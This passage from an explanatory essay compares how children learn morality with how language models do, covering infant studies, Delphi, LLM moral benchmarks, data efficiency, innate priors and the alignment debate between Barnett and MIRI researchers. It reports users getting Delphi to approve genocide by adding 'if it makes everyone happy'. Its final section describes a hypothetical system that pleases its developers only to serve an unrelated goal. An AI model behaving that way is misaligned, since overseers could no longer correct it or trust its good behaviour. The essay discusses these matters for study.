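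ManyBabies 4, a collaboration of 37 laboratories, had a much better chance of detecting a preference for the helper. Its paper, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, analyzed data from 567 infants aged about five to ten months. Of those who saw the climber, 49% chose the helper, compared with 93% in 2007. Other infants saw the characters push a lifeless object instead, and 56% of them chose the character that pushed it up. Neither the 49% nor the 56% differs reliably from chance. The researchers conclude that the preference is weaker than earlier studies suggested, develops later, or doesn't exist.

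Infants may still show a preference for helpers in other ways. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, infants watched a scene involving a ball instead of a hill, and looked more at the helper. Looking may be a less noisy measure than reaching, but an infant can look at a character for many reasons besides approving of it.

Even the original result would not have shown that infants have a sense of right and wrong, because an infant who reaches for the helper may only want a useful companion. *Moral judgment and action in preverbal infants and toddlers* (2013) makes the much bigger claim that people are born with a moral core that stays essentially intact throughout life and limits what later experience can change. The hill experiment now gives that claim very little support.

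### From broken cups to intentions

Jean Piaget told children about a well-meaning child who accidentally breaks 15 cups and another who breaks one cup while misbehaving. Children of six or seven typically said the child who broke 15 was naughtier. Older children blamed the one with bad intentions.

Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) found a similar shift between the ages of four and eight. *Study examines development of perception of morality* (The Brown Daily Herald, 2013) describes one of their picture stories. An apple rolls into one character's basket, so he steals it without meaning to. Another character means to steal an apple, but it falls from his basket and he goes home without it. Children began to consider intentions when judging who was naughty before they did so when judging who deserved punishment. A child could therefore think that the accidental thief wasn't naughty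 and still want him punished.

Some of this slowness may come from how researchers word their questions. Neuroscience News' *Study Challenges Widely Held View About Children's Moral Judgement* reports that in two of the most influential studies, many adults also judged by outcome. Adults know the difference between an accident and an attempted theft, so the wording of the question may have led them to answer this way. When Nobes, Panagiotaki and Bartholomew (2016) changed the wording, children of five or six relied more on intention than on outcome. With simpler tasks, even three-year-olds can take intentions into account, according to *Explaining the U-Shaped Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgments*.

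Children find it harder to use false beliefs than intentions in moral judgements. Suppose a girl throws away her brother's drawing because she thinks it is scrap paper. To excuse her, a child has to work out what she believed, infer what she was trying to do, and conclude that she meant no harm. Proft and Rakoczy (2018) found that children can in principle use a false belief in a moral judgement much as they use an intention, but that many tasks require too many steps of inference. A child who can predict that Maxi will look for his chocolate where he left it, unaware that it has been moved, may therefore still blame someone for an honest mistake.

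*Intention Attribution and the Development of Moral Evaluation* describes a proposal that moral judgment develops in a U shape, with infants and older children taking intentions into account and preschoolers mostly ignoring them. The claim about infants is now the least certain part because it rests partly on experiments with helpers and hinderers.

Children seem to separate morality from convention earlier. By about four, many say hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but wearing pyjamas to nursery would be fine if the rules changed. Proft and Rakoczy found that children and adults pay more attention to a person's state of mind when she has done something immoral than when she has only broken a convention.

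Ideas of fairness take longer to develop and differ between societies. Peter Blake and colleagues (2015) studied pairs of children in seven societies, letting one child in each pair accept or reject a division of sweets for both. By middle childhood, children in all seven societies rejected divisions that gave them less than their partner. Children in only three, the United States, Canada and Uganda, also came to reject divisions that gave them more, and they did so later. Adults disagree just as much. Some societies regard favouring relatives as corrupt, while in others, according to *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017), people would think it monstrous to hire a stranger over one's own brother. Whatever infants start with, they can't be born knowing which of these norms their society follows.

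### What parents teach

The psychologist Martin Hoffman estimated that every six to nine minutes, or about 50 times a day, parents press children between two and ten to change what they are doing. He drew on studies in which observers in families' homes recorded what parents and children did. The observers' presence may have changed how often parents intervened. Many of these corrections also have little to do with morality, since they are about noise, mess or hot stoves.

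The corrections also leave out most of what a child has to learn. A child told "Give that back" still has to work out whether the rule covers all toys, toys that belong to someone, or only toys whose owner is crying. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues write that young children rarely hear explicit instructions about abstract moral principles. They cite a 2008 study by Wright and Bartsch, but it looked at the everyday conversations of only two children, so the claim needs better evidence. Still, parents probably don't tell toddlers how to weigh a cousin's interests against those of several strangers.

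### A moral grammar

The legal scholar John Mikhail argues that what children see and hear is too thin to explain what they come to know. His model is Noam Chomsky's argument about language, that children learn grammar from too little evidence to have learned it from evidence alone. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People's moral judgements follow abstract distinctions that most of them can't state.
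2. The examples and corrections that children receive fit many other distinctions equally well.
3. Children still converge on the same ones.
4. So children are born with a *moral grammar*, a set of principles that limits which moralities they consider.

The standard illustration is a runaway trolley heading for five people. Most people think that a bystander may switch it to a side track where it will kill one person, but that she may not push a man off a bridge so that his body stops it, even though one person dies in either case. Few parents ever explain why the two cases differ. On Mikhail's account, people treat the death on the side track as a side effect of saving the five, whereas pushing the man uses him as a means.

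The key question is whether the evidence really is too limited to learn commonsense morality from. Evidence that is too limited for one learner may be enough for another that uses it better.

Shaun Nichols and colleagues argued in 2016 that simple statistics would let children get a long way. They wanted to explain why people think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Suppose that Ines, who is four, hears adults telling other children off about litter, and she considers two rules:

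- *Narrow:* don't drop litter.
- *Wide:* don't leave litter on the ground, whoever dropped it.

Suppose there are ten ways to break the narrow rule. The wide rule forbids those ten and also ten ways of walking past someone else's litter. If the wide rule were in force and adults scolded offenders at random, half of the scoldings would be for walking past. Ines hears three, and all are for dropping litter. The wide rule gives that a chance of (1/2)³, or 1 in 8, while the narrow rule makes it certain. If she began by thinking the rules equally likely, then

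chance of the narrow rule = 1 ÷ (1 + 1/8) ≈ 89%

She has learned from three examples that walking past is probably allowed, although nobody told her so. A single scolding for walking past would rule out the narrow rule. Nichols and colleagues found that adults draw similar conclusions when they guess an unfamiliar rule from a few examples.

The calculation is sensitive to the assumption that adults scold at random. If adults believed in the wide rule but were nine times as likely to notice a child dropping litter as one walking past it, the chance that three scoldings would all be for dropping would be 0.9³, or 73%. The narrow rule would then be only 58% likely. A child who didn't allow for what adults notice would learn a narrower rule than theirs.

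Ines also had only two rules to choose from, and she needed to understand the difference between doing and allowing before she could consider either. Mikhail could reply that the moral grammar contains exactly such distinctions. Nichols and colleagues show that children may need less innate morality than he supposes, but not where the ideas in the candidate rules come from.

### Learning whose interests count

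Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues apply the same kind of reasoning to a different part of morality, which is how much weight to give to different people. In their model, a person choosing between options adds up how well off everyone would be, multiplying each person's welfare by a weight. For a choice that doesn't affect her own welfare, this comes to:

score of an option = sum of (weight of each person × that person's welfare)

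The weights depend on relationships. Someone may get weight for being a relative, belonging to the same group, having returned favours, being in good standing with a wider circle of people who cooperate, or just being a person.

Suppose Rosa gives every person a weight of 0.2 and her relatives an extra 0.3, so her cousin counts for 0.5 and a stranger for 0.2. She can do a favour worth 10 for her cousin or one worth 20 for a stranger. The favour to her cousin scores 5 and the one to the stranger scores 4, so she helps her cousin. If the favour to the stranger were worth 30, it would score 6, and she would help the stranger.

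A child who saw both choices could infer that a cousin matters between two and three times as much to Rosa as a stranger does. The child could then predict how Rosa would treat a cousin neither of them had met. In the model, people in the same group tend to have similar weights, so what the child learns about Rosa is some evidence about her neighbours.

The researchers tested this in a simulated society of 20 people in two groups. The learner observed up to 2,000 decisions, nearly all by its relatives and members of its own group. Its estimates of their weights quickly became accurate, but its estimates for the other group remained very uncertain.

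Working out other people's values doesn't give the learner those values, so the model includes two further processes. The learner moves its own weights towards those of the people it cares about, and it also adjusts its weights to fit its feelings about particular people. If a girl whose family distrusts outsiders becomes fond of one, she may find it easiest to make her weights consistent with her feelings by valuing all outsiders more. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest this could help explain why attitudes to same-sex marriage changed so fast.

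The model shows that such a learner could pick up a local morality from examples, but the researchers tested it in simulations, not on children. They also built a lot into the learner from the start. It can tell who is related to whom, assumes that people's choices are noisily rational, and is inclined to give other people's welfare some weight. The model doesn't cover promises, privacy or lying, except where they affect someone's welfare.

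### Delphi

In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI put a system called Delphi online. Anyone could type in a situation and get a moral verdict. "Killing a bear" was wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" was okay, and "killing a bear to please a child" was wrong.

In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe building Delphi from a language model that already had extra training on commonsense questions. They then trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations. According to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the collection combines several existing datasets, for which researchers had paid people online to judge situations. Most of those people were educated white Americans. The Norm Bank doesn't separate morality from manners, because Jiang and colleagues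 accept recent arguments that no coherent line divides them. For example, wearing a bright orange shirt to a funeral breaks a rule about clothes and may also hurt the widow.

On situations it hadn't seen, Delphi matched the human judgement 92.8% of the time. It reached 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the Norm Bank's examples, or about 1,700. The model must therefore have had much of what it needed for ordinary verdicts before this training.

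Delphi became notorious for its mistakes. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, it approved of almost anything, including genocide, when users added "if it makes everyone happy". It judged drunk driving wrong but accepted "having a few beers while driving because it hurts no-one". Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* recounts that Delphi approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children, but not $15 billion. The website added a disclaimer within days.

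Visitors were looking for absurd answers, so the ones they found don't show how often Delphi went wrong in ordinary use. They do show that an average score can hide how serious an error is, since approving of genocide counts as one error, the same as wrongly calling a phone call rude. Jiang and colleagues note that the Norm Bank contains few questions like "mass genocide for greater good". People seldom ask each other about such things because the answer is obvious.

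The researchers looked for biases more systematically by combining 38 human rights with 213 descriptions of people. Delphi denied the right in 1.3% of about 8,000 cases, most often for the poor and the homeless. When they added "should" to every statement, as in "poor people should have the right to own property", the figure fell to 0.2%. Some of the apparent bias may therefore have been a description of how the world treats poor people. Delphi also rated eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there find it offensive.

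### Language models without a moral textbook

Jiang and colleagues gave the same test to general language models. GPT-3 matched the human judgements 60.2% of the time and GPT-4 79.5%. The researchers conclude that machines need explicit moral teaching in addition to general training. Their own results make this doubtful, because GPT-3's score rose to 82.8% when its prompt included some examples. Examples in a prompt don't change a model's connections, and a few of them could hardly teach it morality. They probably showed GPT-3 what kind of answer the researchers wanted, which would mean the lower score understated what it had already learned.

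Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, recall that until recently many people expected moral understanding to require a hand-written moral theory, or some undiscovered equivalent of how people learn morality. Instead, training models to predict huge amounts of text, followed by ordinary post-training, produced a good deal of moral reasoning. This is a serious problem for the view that machines would find commonsense morality as hard to learn as programmers found it to write down.

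In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that people rated a language model's moral advice as highly as that of an expert ethicist. But advice can be popular because it is fluent and polite, and according to Scientific American, it is hard to separate the appeal of a model's advice from its delivery.

Vanessa Cheung and colleagues found a more serious problem in 2025, when they gave moral dilemmas to people and to language models. People tend to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful failures to act, and the models did so even more strongly. Most of the models, unlike the people, were also biased towards answering "no". For example, a model may say no when asked whether to tell a friend about her husband's affair, and no again when asked whether to keep quiet about it, which is the opposite advice. The bias seemed to come from post-training. A model could agree with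 people on thousands of ordinary cases and still have this bias, because a test that words each question only one way would not reveal it.

### Performance and competence

Problems like this led Julia Haas and colleagues, in a 2026 article in *Nature*, to distinguish producing acceptable answers (moral performance) from producing them because of the considerations that make them right (moral competence). *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises their main worry, the facsimile problem: a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it.

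The philosopher Joshua May, who co-wrote the article, explains in UAB Reporter (2026) that researchers could test for moral competence by asking questions that cannot have appeared in any model's training data and varying the details. For example, lying to your wife is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning her surprise party, so a competent model's answer should change when that detail is added. It should stay the same whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. Models have failed simpler checks, sometimes giving opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or open-ended. May doesn't think current systems are morally competent, though he says future ones might be.

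Most research hasn't tested for competence. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the subject and found that they focused too much on models' verdicts and too little on their reasoning. Studies that do examine the reasoning have produced conflicting results. Shaw and colleagues (2026) put short, unrelated emotional stories before moral questions. According to Zhu and Lazar, this could shift models' judgements by more than 30%, even when the right answer was fairly clear.

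Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, used some of the same stories and reached a more favorable conclusion. They asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, with and without distractions such as irrelevant details or an unrelated conversation. The distractions often changed how many features the models listed, but the content of the lists stayed much the same.

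The two findings are compatible, since a juror may list the same facts before and after a sad film and still give a harsher verdict after it. The test measures only whether the lists stay similar, so a model that made the same mistake every time would pass. Kilov and colleagues rely on earlier comparisons with people to show that the models' lists are good when there are no distractions.

The largest dispute concerns a test by Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*. Professional philosophers wrote checklists of what a good analysis of each of 1,000 dilemmas should include, and models' answers satisfied only about 60–75% of them. Zhu and Lazar object that the philosophers wrote checklists while the models wrote essays, and no sensible essay mentions everything. So they asked the models to write checklists too:

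| Model | Share of the philosophers' points in its checklist | Score for its essays |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' checklists broke MoReBench's rule about how general the items should be. When they rewrote those checklists, the models' essay scores rose by an average of 18.4 percentage points, so the apparent weakness in the models' moral reasoning was partly due to faulty marking.

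They also report that the philosophers missed more than twice as many points on the models' checklists as the models missed on the philosophers'. This is less convincing, because one of the two methods for deciding which points were missing relied on the judgement of GPT-5.4, whose own checklists came out best. A longer checklist also isn't necessarily better, since a moral adviser has to know what to leave out.

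In the table, LLaMA 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a good home computer, covered more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Even a model this small can apparently learn from text which considerations might matter in a dilemma. Yet its essays scored about 18 points lower than Gemini's. Proft and Rakoczy's children had a similar difficulty. They could understand what someone falsely believed and still leave it out when deciding whether she had done wrong.

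## How much data and built-in structure these abilities took

Children and language models both become able to predict what someone with a false belief will do, and to recognise which facts matter in a moral dilemma. Children do so after hearing far less language than a model trains on. To compare what these abilities required, we have to consider how much data each learner took in and how much structure it started with.

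### Words and tokens

A child who hears 3,600 words an hour, eight hours a day, from her first birthday to her fifth will hear about 42 million words. *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* bases this calculation on the average rate in one set of recordings and calls the total conservative. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, Frank (2023) estimates a wider range, from about 100,000 words a month where people talk little to as many as about a million where they talk a lot, or 6 million to 60 million words by the age of five. A twenty-year-old who has read two or three books a week for years may have taken in 400 million.

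Language models learn from *tokens*, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. GPT-3 trained on about 500 billion of them. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) reports that modern models often train on one to ten trillion words. The table shows how many times more language such a model receives than a person does.

| Person | Words heard or read | Model with 1 trillion | Model with 10 trillion |
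|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old, little talk at home | 6 million | 170,000 times | 1.7 million times |
| Five-year-old, eight hours a day | 42 million | 24,000 times | 240,000 times |
| Five-year-old, a lot of talk at home | 60 million | 17,000 times | 170,000 times |
| Twenty-year-old who reads two or three books a week | 400 million | 2,500 times | 25,000 times |

The ratio for a five-year-old could therefore be anywhere from about 17,000 to 1.7 million. Counting tokens instead of words changes it very little. Some models may fall outside this range, because many companies keep the size of their training data secret.

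*A pipeline for stochastic and controlled generation of realistic language input* cites work by Coffey and colleagues, who estimated that infants receive anywhere from a few hours to several thousand hours of speech a year, depending on whether we include, for example, two adults talking to each other across the room. Researchers also disagree about whether social class explains why some children hear more than others. *Structured Semantic Knowledge Can Emerge Automatically from Predicting Word Sequences* uses an estimate of 6.5 million words a year for a working-class American child, and attributes much of the variation between children to class. But Bergelson and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 40,000 hours of recordings from 1,001 young children around the world and found that class did not explain how much adult talk they heard.

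Word counts also leave out most of what a child experiences. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has had about 22,000 waking hours by her fifth birthday, nearly all of them with someone around. She has seen people reach for things, change their minds and lose their tempers. Watching them probably helps her read goals, but it isn't enough to learn everything, since deaf children with hearing parents watch people just as much and still understand false beliefs years late.

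For morality, we can roughly count the corrections a child receives. Hoffman's estimate of 50 a day between the ages of two and ten comes to about 146,000. That is less than a tenth of the 1.7 million judgements in Delphi's training collection, even though it includes corrections about noise and mess.

Frank suggests three reasons why children need so much less language than models do. Evolution may have given them a head start, they can see and touch what people are talking about, and they take part in conversations instead of only reading them. He adds that some of the gap may come from the tests, because researchers give children simple tasks with plenty of help and give models complicated ones.

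### Models trained on a child's share of words

Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge to train the best language model on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* compares the 100-million-word limit with the number of words a person might encounter in their first 13 years. The fourth round, in 2026, includes models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese, according to *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026).

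These models learn a lot of grammar. In the most widely used test, a model sees pairs of sentences such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", and its score is how often it gives the correct one a higher probability. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. An individual adult scores a little under 90%.

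Small language models do much worse on some constructions that children master. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front, not the first. By about age five, after hearing roughly 50 million words, children process sentences much as adults do. Bazin and colleagues found that a standard small model hardly beat guessing on questions, whether it had trained on 10 million words or 50 million.

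The models are also weaker at understanding than at grammar. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some entries matched a model with 70 billion adjustable connections on the grammar test but did worse than both that model and people on a set of comprehension tasks. In a related study by Askari and colleagues, models trained on 100 million words were far worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation, such as being relevant and truthful.

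The organisers also found that models trained on so little data can't reliably learn a new task from examples in the prompt. GPT-3 relied on this ability when a few examples raised its score on Delphi's test of moral judgement. Charpentier and colleagues cite research suggesting that the necessary mechanism develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, several times what even a keen reader takes in by age twenty. Children can learn a new board game from a short explanation, so they must do it some other way.

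Feng and colleagues trained models on transcripts of videos that the BabyView project recorded at home from the viewpoint of children aged 6 to 36 months. The transcripts came from 20 English-speaking families and totaled about 2.8 million tokens. One model trained on the whole set chose the grammatical sentence 67% of the time. On a test of everyday knowledge, including social knowledge, it scored 50%, the same as guessing. This isn't quite a fair comparison with a child, since 2.8 million tokens is less than half of Frank's lowest estimate for a five-year-old.

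Those models were trained on the transcripts without the video. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues reported in *Science* that they had trained a network on both, using 61 hours of recordings from a camera worn by one child between 6 and 25 months old. Given a word and four pictures, the network chose the matching picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. So a network can learn some names for things from a small part of one child's experience. The test covered words such as "ball", but not whether the network could tell what anyone wanted or believed.

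Bazin and colleagues argue that the failure of current models doesn't show that children are born with knowledge of grammar, because other learners without such knowledge might succeed. They also disagree with researchers who believe language models have refuted the idea, because the models that do well have trained on far more words than any child hears. They point out that models learn about as much grammar from Wikipedia as from the same amount of speech to children. Either speech to children is no more informative than an encyclopaedia, or children use something in it that the models don't use, such as who is talking to them.

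The competition has also tested rough versions of Frank's other two explanations. In 2025, entrants could train a model on pictures as well as text, or let it learn from a larger model that corrected or scored what it wrote. Neither approach has beaten training on text alone. But captioned pictures are a poor substitute for being in a room with other people, so this result is weak evidence about how much children gain from seeing what happens around them and joining in.

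### Why a prior saves data

A learner that starts with better assumptions needs fewer examples, and a standard result in learning theory shows by how much. Suppose a calendar program is choosing from a set of rules, H, for which meetings it may move, and it adopts any rule that fits all the examples it has seen. We want it to make mistakes on at most 1% of future meetings (ε = 0.01), and we accept a 5% chance that it won't achieve this (δ = 0.05). If m is the number of examples, it is enough to have

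m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) ÷ ε

where |H| is the number of rules in the set. The proof is short:

1. Call a rule bad if it is wrong about more than 1% of meetings. A bad rule fits one randomly chosen example with a probability below 0.99.
2. It fits m examples with a probability below 0.99^m, which is less than e^(−0.01m).
3. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is less than |H| × e^(−0.01m).
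4. If we require this to be at most 5% and solve for m, we get the formula.

With 2^1000 possible rules, the program needs about 69,600 examples. If prior knowledge narrows these to a particular 2^100 that include the right rule, it needs about 7,200. Each piece of prior knowledge that halves the number of rules saves about 69 examples.

The formula leaves out several things that matter for alignment. It holds only if the right rule is in the set, so a program that starts with the wrong 2^100 rules may never learn. It also requires future meetings to resemble the examples, which we can't count on in unforeseen situations, and every example to be labelled correctly. Maya's second slice of cake has no such label, because a record of what she ate doesn't show whether she wanted to eat it. The formula also leaves out how much computation it takes to find a rule that fits.

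The number of examples the formula gives is sufficient but often far more than necessary. For a network with a billion connections, each stored in 16 bits, it gives about 1.1 trillion. Networks often need far fewer because they learn some rules more readily than others. Bazin and colleagues distinguish such soft preferences from hard limits on what a learner can consider. A soft preference can save as much data as a hard limit. If the learner gives the right rule a prior probability p, then ln(1/p) can replace ln|H|. A program that gives the right rule a probability of 1 in 2^100 therefore needs about 7,200 examples, even if it rules out none of the 2^1000 possible rules.

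*Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* shows the same trade-off in an experiment where networks had to predict whether an actor would go left or right. People and animals followed an object to its new place, while things such as books and suitcases repeated their earlier path. Some networks also received a label for each actor, "animate" or "inanimate", without being told what it meant. These networks learned to predict perfectly from 320 examples. Networks without the label reached about 80% accuracy, and 87% with four times as many examples.

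The label helped so much because the researchers had already chosen the one distinction that mattered. Finding that distinction also takes work. A language model learns such distinctions during pretraining, which is why Delphi did nearly as well with 1,700 judgements as with 1.7 million. A child may be born with some of that work already done.

### What the genome could have built in

The human genome has about three billion base pairs. At two bits each, that is 750 megabytes. The brain has about 86 billion neurons and roughly 100 trillion connections between them. Just listing which neuron each connection leads to would take about 450 terabytes, or 600,000 times as much information as the genome can hold.

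The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this the *genomic bottleneck* in a 2019 article in *Nature Communications*. He concluded that genes must specify general rules for wiring a brain, not the individual connections. He still thinks much of animal behaviour is innate, since many animals can do complicated things soon after birth.

The genome is too small to hold a complete wiring diagram of the brain, but it could still encode a strong prior. In the calendar example, narrowing 2^1000 possible rules to the right 2^100 could take as little as 900 bits, or about 113 bytes. So the genome has plenty of room for useful assumptions about people. It is harder to explain how genes, which are fixed at conception, could refer to a concept the brain forms only years later.

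Alex Turner argues in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes mostly can't specify human values directly. He compares the genome to engineers who want an AI to value trees. They expect the AI to develop a concept of a tree during training, but they can't write a program now that will find the concept later, because they don't know which connections will represent it. Turner assumes that the cortex, where most human concepts form, starts out wired more or less at random. On his account, genes could build a detector for cute faces, because signals from the eye arrive at predictable places, but not one that responds when you think about death, your family or cheating on your partner. He infers that genes supply fairly simple machinery and that most values develop through learning.

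Turner argues that an innate circuit couldn't rely on a concept forming in roughly the same part of every brain. His best evidence is that the brains of people born blind are organised very differently than those of sighted people. If caring about others depended on a circuit that looked for the concept of a person in the usual place, the circuit would miss it in blind people, and they would care less about others.

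Turner has become less sure of his conclusion. In August 2022 he gave a 3% chance that genes have access to several interesting kinds of thought. In October 2024 he raised it to 30%, after researchers found a way to control where in a neural network particular things are learned. He doesn't know whether genes do anything similar, but he thinks they might.

Steven Byrnes agrees that the brain learns its concepts from scratch, and proposes a way for genes to influence them anyway. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he divides the brain into a part that learns, which includes the cortex, and a part that steers, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes specify the steering part in detail. Fear of spiders would work like this:

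1. An innate circuit in the brainstem reacts to anything small that skitters. It is crude, so it also reacts to centipedes.
2. The reaction makes you jump and pulls your attention to the spider, away from whatever you were daydreaming about.
3. A learning circuit notes what you were thinking about when the reaction happened, and learns to predict the reaction from those thoughts.
4. Later, the thought of a spider sets off the reaction by itself, for example when someone says there is one behind you.

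The genes don't have to specify where the concept of a spider is, because the learning circuit finds it. Byrnes thinks the concept of a person works similarly. Innate circuits respond to faces and voices, and the brain learns to connect them with that concept. At certain moments, the brain also briefly ignores signals from its own body so that it can treat an imagined feeling as someone else's. He thinks this is how people come to feel compassion and to want others to like them.

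The evidence is much better for some parts of this account than for others. Nearly all animals have innate behaviours towards their own species, such as mating and caring for young, so they must have some innate way to recognise each other. Byrnes is very confident about the crude detectors and the learning circuits, but calls his explanations of particular social instincts new and speculative. He has shown how genes could make people care about each other without containing the concept of a person, but nobody has yet found the circuits that would confirm his explanation.

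Neither Turner nor Byrnes thinks that genes contain a list of values. Byrnes has guessed that it would take thousands of lines of code to describe the brain's innate rewards, and millions or billions to describe everything an adult likes. They disagree about how specialised the innate rewards are. If a few general rewards are enough, engineers might be able to give an AI similar values through the right experiences. If people care about each other because of particular social drives, engineers would have to discover those drives or invent substitutes.

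### What heritability can show

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, uses a different kind of evidence against Turner. In *The heritability of human values*, he argues that genes influence people's values too much for a theory that puts so much weight on learning. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population, that goes with genetic differences. Researchers often estimate it from twins:

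heritability ≈ 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so doubling the difference between their correlations on a trait gives an estimate of how much of the variation in that trait is due to genes. If scores on a questionnaire about values have a correlation of 0.6 for identical twins and 0.4 for fraternal twins, the estimate is 40%. This assumes, among other things, that parents and others don't treat identical twins more alike in ways that affect the trait.

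A high heritability estimate is good evidence that some genetic differences lead to differences in values, but it doesn't show how. Turkheimer (2024), in *What Does it Mean for Human Behavior to be Heritable?*, discusses a headline about genetics and divorce. Genes can affect divorce without representing marriage. They might make people more impulsive, and impulsive people might divorce more often. Moore and Shenk (2016), in *The heritability fallacy*, go further and say that heritability gives no information about what causes a trait.

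Low heritability doesn't show that a trait is learned, either. Almost everyone is born with two legs, and when someone has fewer, the cause is usually illness or injury. The number of legs a person has is therefore barely heritable, even though genes cause people to grow legs. Similarly, if everyone inherited an identical drive to care for others, twin studies would not detect it.

Quintin Pope, who developed these ideas with Turner, replied to Miller that he expects genes to explain about half the variation in a typical trait, including values. His and Turner's claim is about how genes act, so only extreme heritability would be strong evidence against it. Miller also points out that heritability tends to rise as people grow up, which would be odd if genes only set up a few rewards before birth and upbringing shaped everything else. Byrnes doesn't find this surprising, because a child who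 would enjoy authoritarian ideas may never encounter them at home, and then come to like them when she encounters them as an adult.

Twin and adoption studies are more useful for judging how much parents matter. In *Heritability*, Byrnes uses them to ask whether changing parents' behavior is likely to change how their children turn out. The answer bears directly on Pope and Belrose's argument that crude parenting produces decent adults, because parenting deserves less credit for those adults if it has little effect on them.

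### Two ways to miscount

A child's experience alone doesn't show how much data a machine would need, because the child may have started with some built-in structure. A child who understands false beliefs may have heard roughly 40 million words by then, but she may also have begun with a tendency to watch faces, or with a reaction that marks some of what she sees as important. A machine without these would need more examples or a different kind. People make the same mistake about machines when they say that Delphi learned morality from 1,700 judgements and leave out its pretraining.

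The opposite mistake is to count evolution as more data of the same kind. If one ancestor in each of the last 10,000 generations, going back to about the origin of our species, had heard 50 million words by the age of five, the total would be 500 billion. That is about the number of tokens GPT-3 trained on, so counting this way seems to remove the difference in data between child and machine.

A child doesn't inherit memories of anything her ancestors heard. A baby born to Japanese speakers and adopted in Finland learns Finnish as easily as the children around her. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, explains that the animals in each generation go through many billions of steps of learning, and that what they learned is lost when they die. Natural selection only makes some traits slightly more common in the next generation. Whatever people inherit biologically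 from all that experience has to fit into the genome's 750 megabytes, along with the instructions for building the body. A language model trains directly on what earlier generations wrote down, including their advice, excuses and arguments about who was in the wrong.

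## Whether understanding values leads to acting on them

Language models have trained on so many arguments about who was in the wrong that they can usually identify who was. This doesn't guarantee that they will do the right thing themselves, though Davis saw no obvious difficulty in getting a machine to follow a morality it understood. Models now do well on many tests of moral judgement, so we can check his view against how they behave.

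### Barnett's challenge to the pessimists

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4 should make some well-known pessimists more hopeful. He meant Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned for many years that alignment is very hard. His argument separates three things that a developer might want:

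- *Understanding.* The system has an accurate picture of what people value.
- *Specification.* People can get a usable scoring rule out of the system, which judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would.
- *Motivation.* The system acts to bring about the outcomes that score well.

A system that understands what people value might still lie about it or say nothing, so understanding doesn't guarantee specification. Barnett agreed that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and he didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about them. His claim was about specification, which MIRI had described as hard. GPT-4 was already doing much of it, since it gives reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally does what users mean instead of what they literally say.

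Many readers thought Barnett was accusing MIRI of expecting machines that couldn't understand people. A year later he admitted that his wording had been careless, and he restated the point more simply. Around 2015, he said, many people who worried about AI imagined that programmers would give it a slightly flawed goal, which it would follow literally with disastrous results, but language models mostly don't behave that way.

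### Why the pessimists disagreed

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. He worries about getting the right content into a system's preferences. He compares progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might well use them, but a lack of smooth bearings isn't what prevents people from building it. He considers the process of instilling preferences shaky even for something simple, and thinks the complexity of human values makes it harder still.

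Bensinger thinks beliefs are easier to train than preferences because reality "bites back" when a system believes something false. If a calendar program wrongly believes the interview is tomorrow, its predictions will fail and training can correct the belief. But a program that is indifferent to the candidate's feelings can predict them as well as one that cares, so improving its predictions won't make it kinder.

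A commenter called 1a3orn objected that developers choose what training corrects, so they can penalise unkindness as well as error, and move on to subtler mistakes as the obvious ones disappear. For example, a system that has learned never to lie could then learn that it is fine to lie to Nazis. Bensinger answered that training can't penalise a bad motive that produces good behaviour. A system with an unrelated goal might work out that pleasing its developers will help it achieve that goal, and it would then score as well as a system with the intended goal.

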